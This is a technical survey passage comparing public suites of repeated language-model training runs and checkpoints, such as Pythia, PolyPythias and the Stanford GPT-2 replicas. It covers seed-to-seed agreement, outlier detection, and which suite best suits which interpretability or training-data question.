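Timaeus, a research group that studies how networks develop during training, has published a model called GPT-2 small, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The name is misleading, because the configuration file shows that the model has the 12 layers and the width of GPT-2 small but otherwise uses the GPT-NeoX architecture, as Pythia does. This architecture marks a token's position by rotating queries and keys, whereas GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to the token's embedding. It also feeds the same input to the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer, so a neuron can't use the output of an attention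 head in its own layer. In GPT-2 it can, which matters for any circuit that combines a head and a neuron from the same layer.

*open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025) is designed for comparing training data and covers eight datasets at four model sizes. The best datasets ranked in the same order at every size. With 1.7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, the models trained on two of the datasets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, averaged 0.57 and 0.56 on 11 tests. But the paper reports no repeated seeds, so readers can't tell whether such a small gap is more than chance.

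| Suite | Models | Runs of each model | Checkpoints per run | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford replicas (2021) | GPT-2, 124M and 355M | 5 | about 609 | OpenWebText, 210 billion tokens |
| MultiBERTs (2021) | BERT, 110M | 25 | 28, for five runs only | books and Wikipedia |
| Pythia (2023) | 70M to 12B | 1 per version of the data | 154 | the Pile, 300 billion tokens |
| PolyPythias (2025) | Pythia, 14M to 410M | 10, including the original | 154 | the Pile, 300 billion tokens |
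| Parc (2025) | Pythia, Mamba and RWKV, 130M to 169M | 6 | 73 | OpenWebText, 2 billion tokens |
| Timaeus's GPT-2 small | GPT-NeoX design, 162M | unclear, but the file name refers to seed 5 | one every 100 steps | not stated in the configuration |
| open-sci-ref (2025) | 130M to 1.7B | apparently 1 per dataset | several | eight datasets, up to 1 trillion tokens |

No suite in the table has repeated runs above 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design and different seeds, but the checkpoints are not public.

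### PolyPythias

PolyPythias is the closest newer equivalent of the replicas. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each of the 45 runs has 154 checkpoints, for a total of 6,930 new checkpoints.

The accuracy of the models on multiple-choice tests was nearly the same across seeds, with two exceptions. Individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each new run's answers with those of the original, seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

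κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance alone would produce 25 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. Two runs can therefore have almost equal scores and still disagree on more than a third. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models initially choose the same wrong default answer, so it probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

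These comparisons have a flaw at the two smallest sizes, 14 and 31 million parameters. According to Pythia Paths, an independent guide to the suite, seed 0 at these sizes was trained on the Pile without duplicates, while the other nine seeds used the standard Pile. EleutherAI corrected the model names in early 2026. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* list on Hugging Face fits this account, since it includes the deduplicated original for these two sizes and the standard one for the other three. The measured agreement at the two sizes thus reflects a difference in data as well as in seed.

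Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal vectors. Most of this information appeared between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, or after roughly 2 to 21 billion tokens. The curves for different model sizes were very similar, with average correlations of 0.94 or higher, so a small model is a good guide to a larger one for this kind of question.

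### Outliers among the PolyPythias runs

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size, whose loss spiked during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found them by flagging any run whose final accuracy on a test was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size.

This rule would not work for the replicas. An extreme value also increases the standard deviation, so in a sample of *n* runs no value can be more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from the mean. That limit is about 2.8 for ten runs but only 1.8 for five, so the rule would not flag a replica even if it failed completely.

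Another method uses the weights themselves. For every checkpoint, van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics such as the average size and variance of the weights. They then fitted a hidden Markov model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs went through the states in the same order, while the two outliers skipped a state and later returned to earlier ones. The outliers began to deviate long before their accuracy fell.

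The method has limited use as an early warning, because it predicted final accuracy reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. At the largest size, the time spent in each state explained 99 percent of the variance in final accuracy, but there were only ten runs, and the two outliers accounted for most of that variance. The method should still work for finding faults after training. Applied to the medium replicas, it might show when arwen began to differ from the others.

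### Starting weights and data order

In the 45 main runs, the seed changes both the starting weights and the training batches, so a difference between runs could come from either or both. That applies to the nine Pythia-14M runs in *Start Making Sense(s)*, in which the most important heads were in different layers from run to run. The training software shuffled the documents before cutting them into sequences, so runs with different seeds have different sequences, not just a different order.

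Six additional runs with 160 million parameters separate the two causes. According to EleutherAI's list, three differ from the original only in data order and three only in starting weights. Van der Wal and colleagues don't seem to report separate results for these runs, so the comparison is still open. Three runs of each kind could reveal a large difference between the two causes but not a small one.

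EleutherAI also publishes the shuffled data for each seed. Researchers can use these files to reproduce the exact order in which a run read its training text, according to the *pythia-410m-seed8* page. For the replicas, they have to reconstruct the order from Stanford's code.

### Choosing a suite

The replicas remain the best choice for checking a finding about GPT-2. Like OpenAI's model, they use the GPT-2 tokenizer, learned position vectors and the same sequence of attention and feed-forward parts. A neuron for a particular word fragment may have no counterpart in Pythia simply because Pythia's tokenizer splits the word differently, an explanation that the shared tokenizer rules out for the replicas.

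The replicas are also better for finding when changes happen after the first billion tokens. Between 1 and 4 billion tokens, when many attention heads specialise, a Pythia run has three checkpoints and a replica has about 60. *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) fills part of this gap with a new run of Pythia-160M, saved every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. Its loss differed from that of EleutherAI's deduplicated model by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. This is only one run, so it can't show how much the timing varies between seeds.

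The replicas are also useful for studying the effects of repeated text, because they were trained on OpenWebText about 23 times over. The Pythia models went through the Pile roughly once, so they are better for testing whether a model memorizes a passage after training on it a single time.

For most other questions, a newer suite is preferable:

- PolyPythias has twice as many runs per size, which helps with less common outcomes, and its 160-million-parameter models can separate starting weights from data order.
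- Pythia is the best option for trends with size, though only its smaller models have repeated runs to show whether a trend is larger than the variation between seeds.
- Parc allows comparisons between architectures, but only for early training.
- open-sci-ref is suited to questions about training data. Its design is also closer to that of recent models, with gated neurons and QK-Norm.

A researcher can test a claim about transformers in general on both the replicas and Pythia. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads and the same width as GPT-2 small, so tests for a head found in OpenAI's model need few changes to run on the five small replicas and the ten Pythia-160M runs. If the head appears in all fifteen, it doesn't depend on OpenWebText or on GPT-2's way of representing positions.
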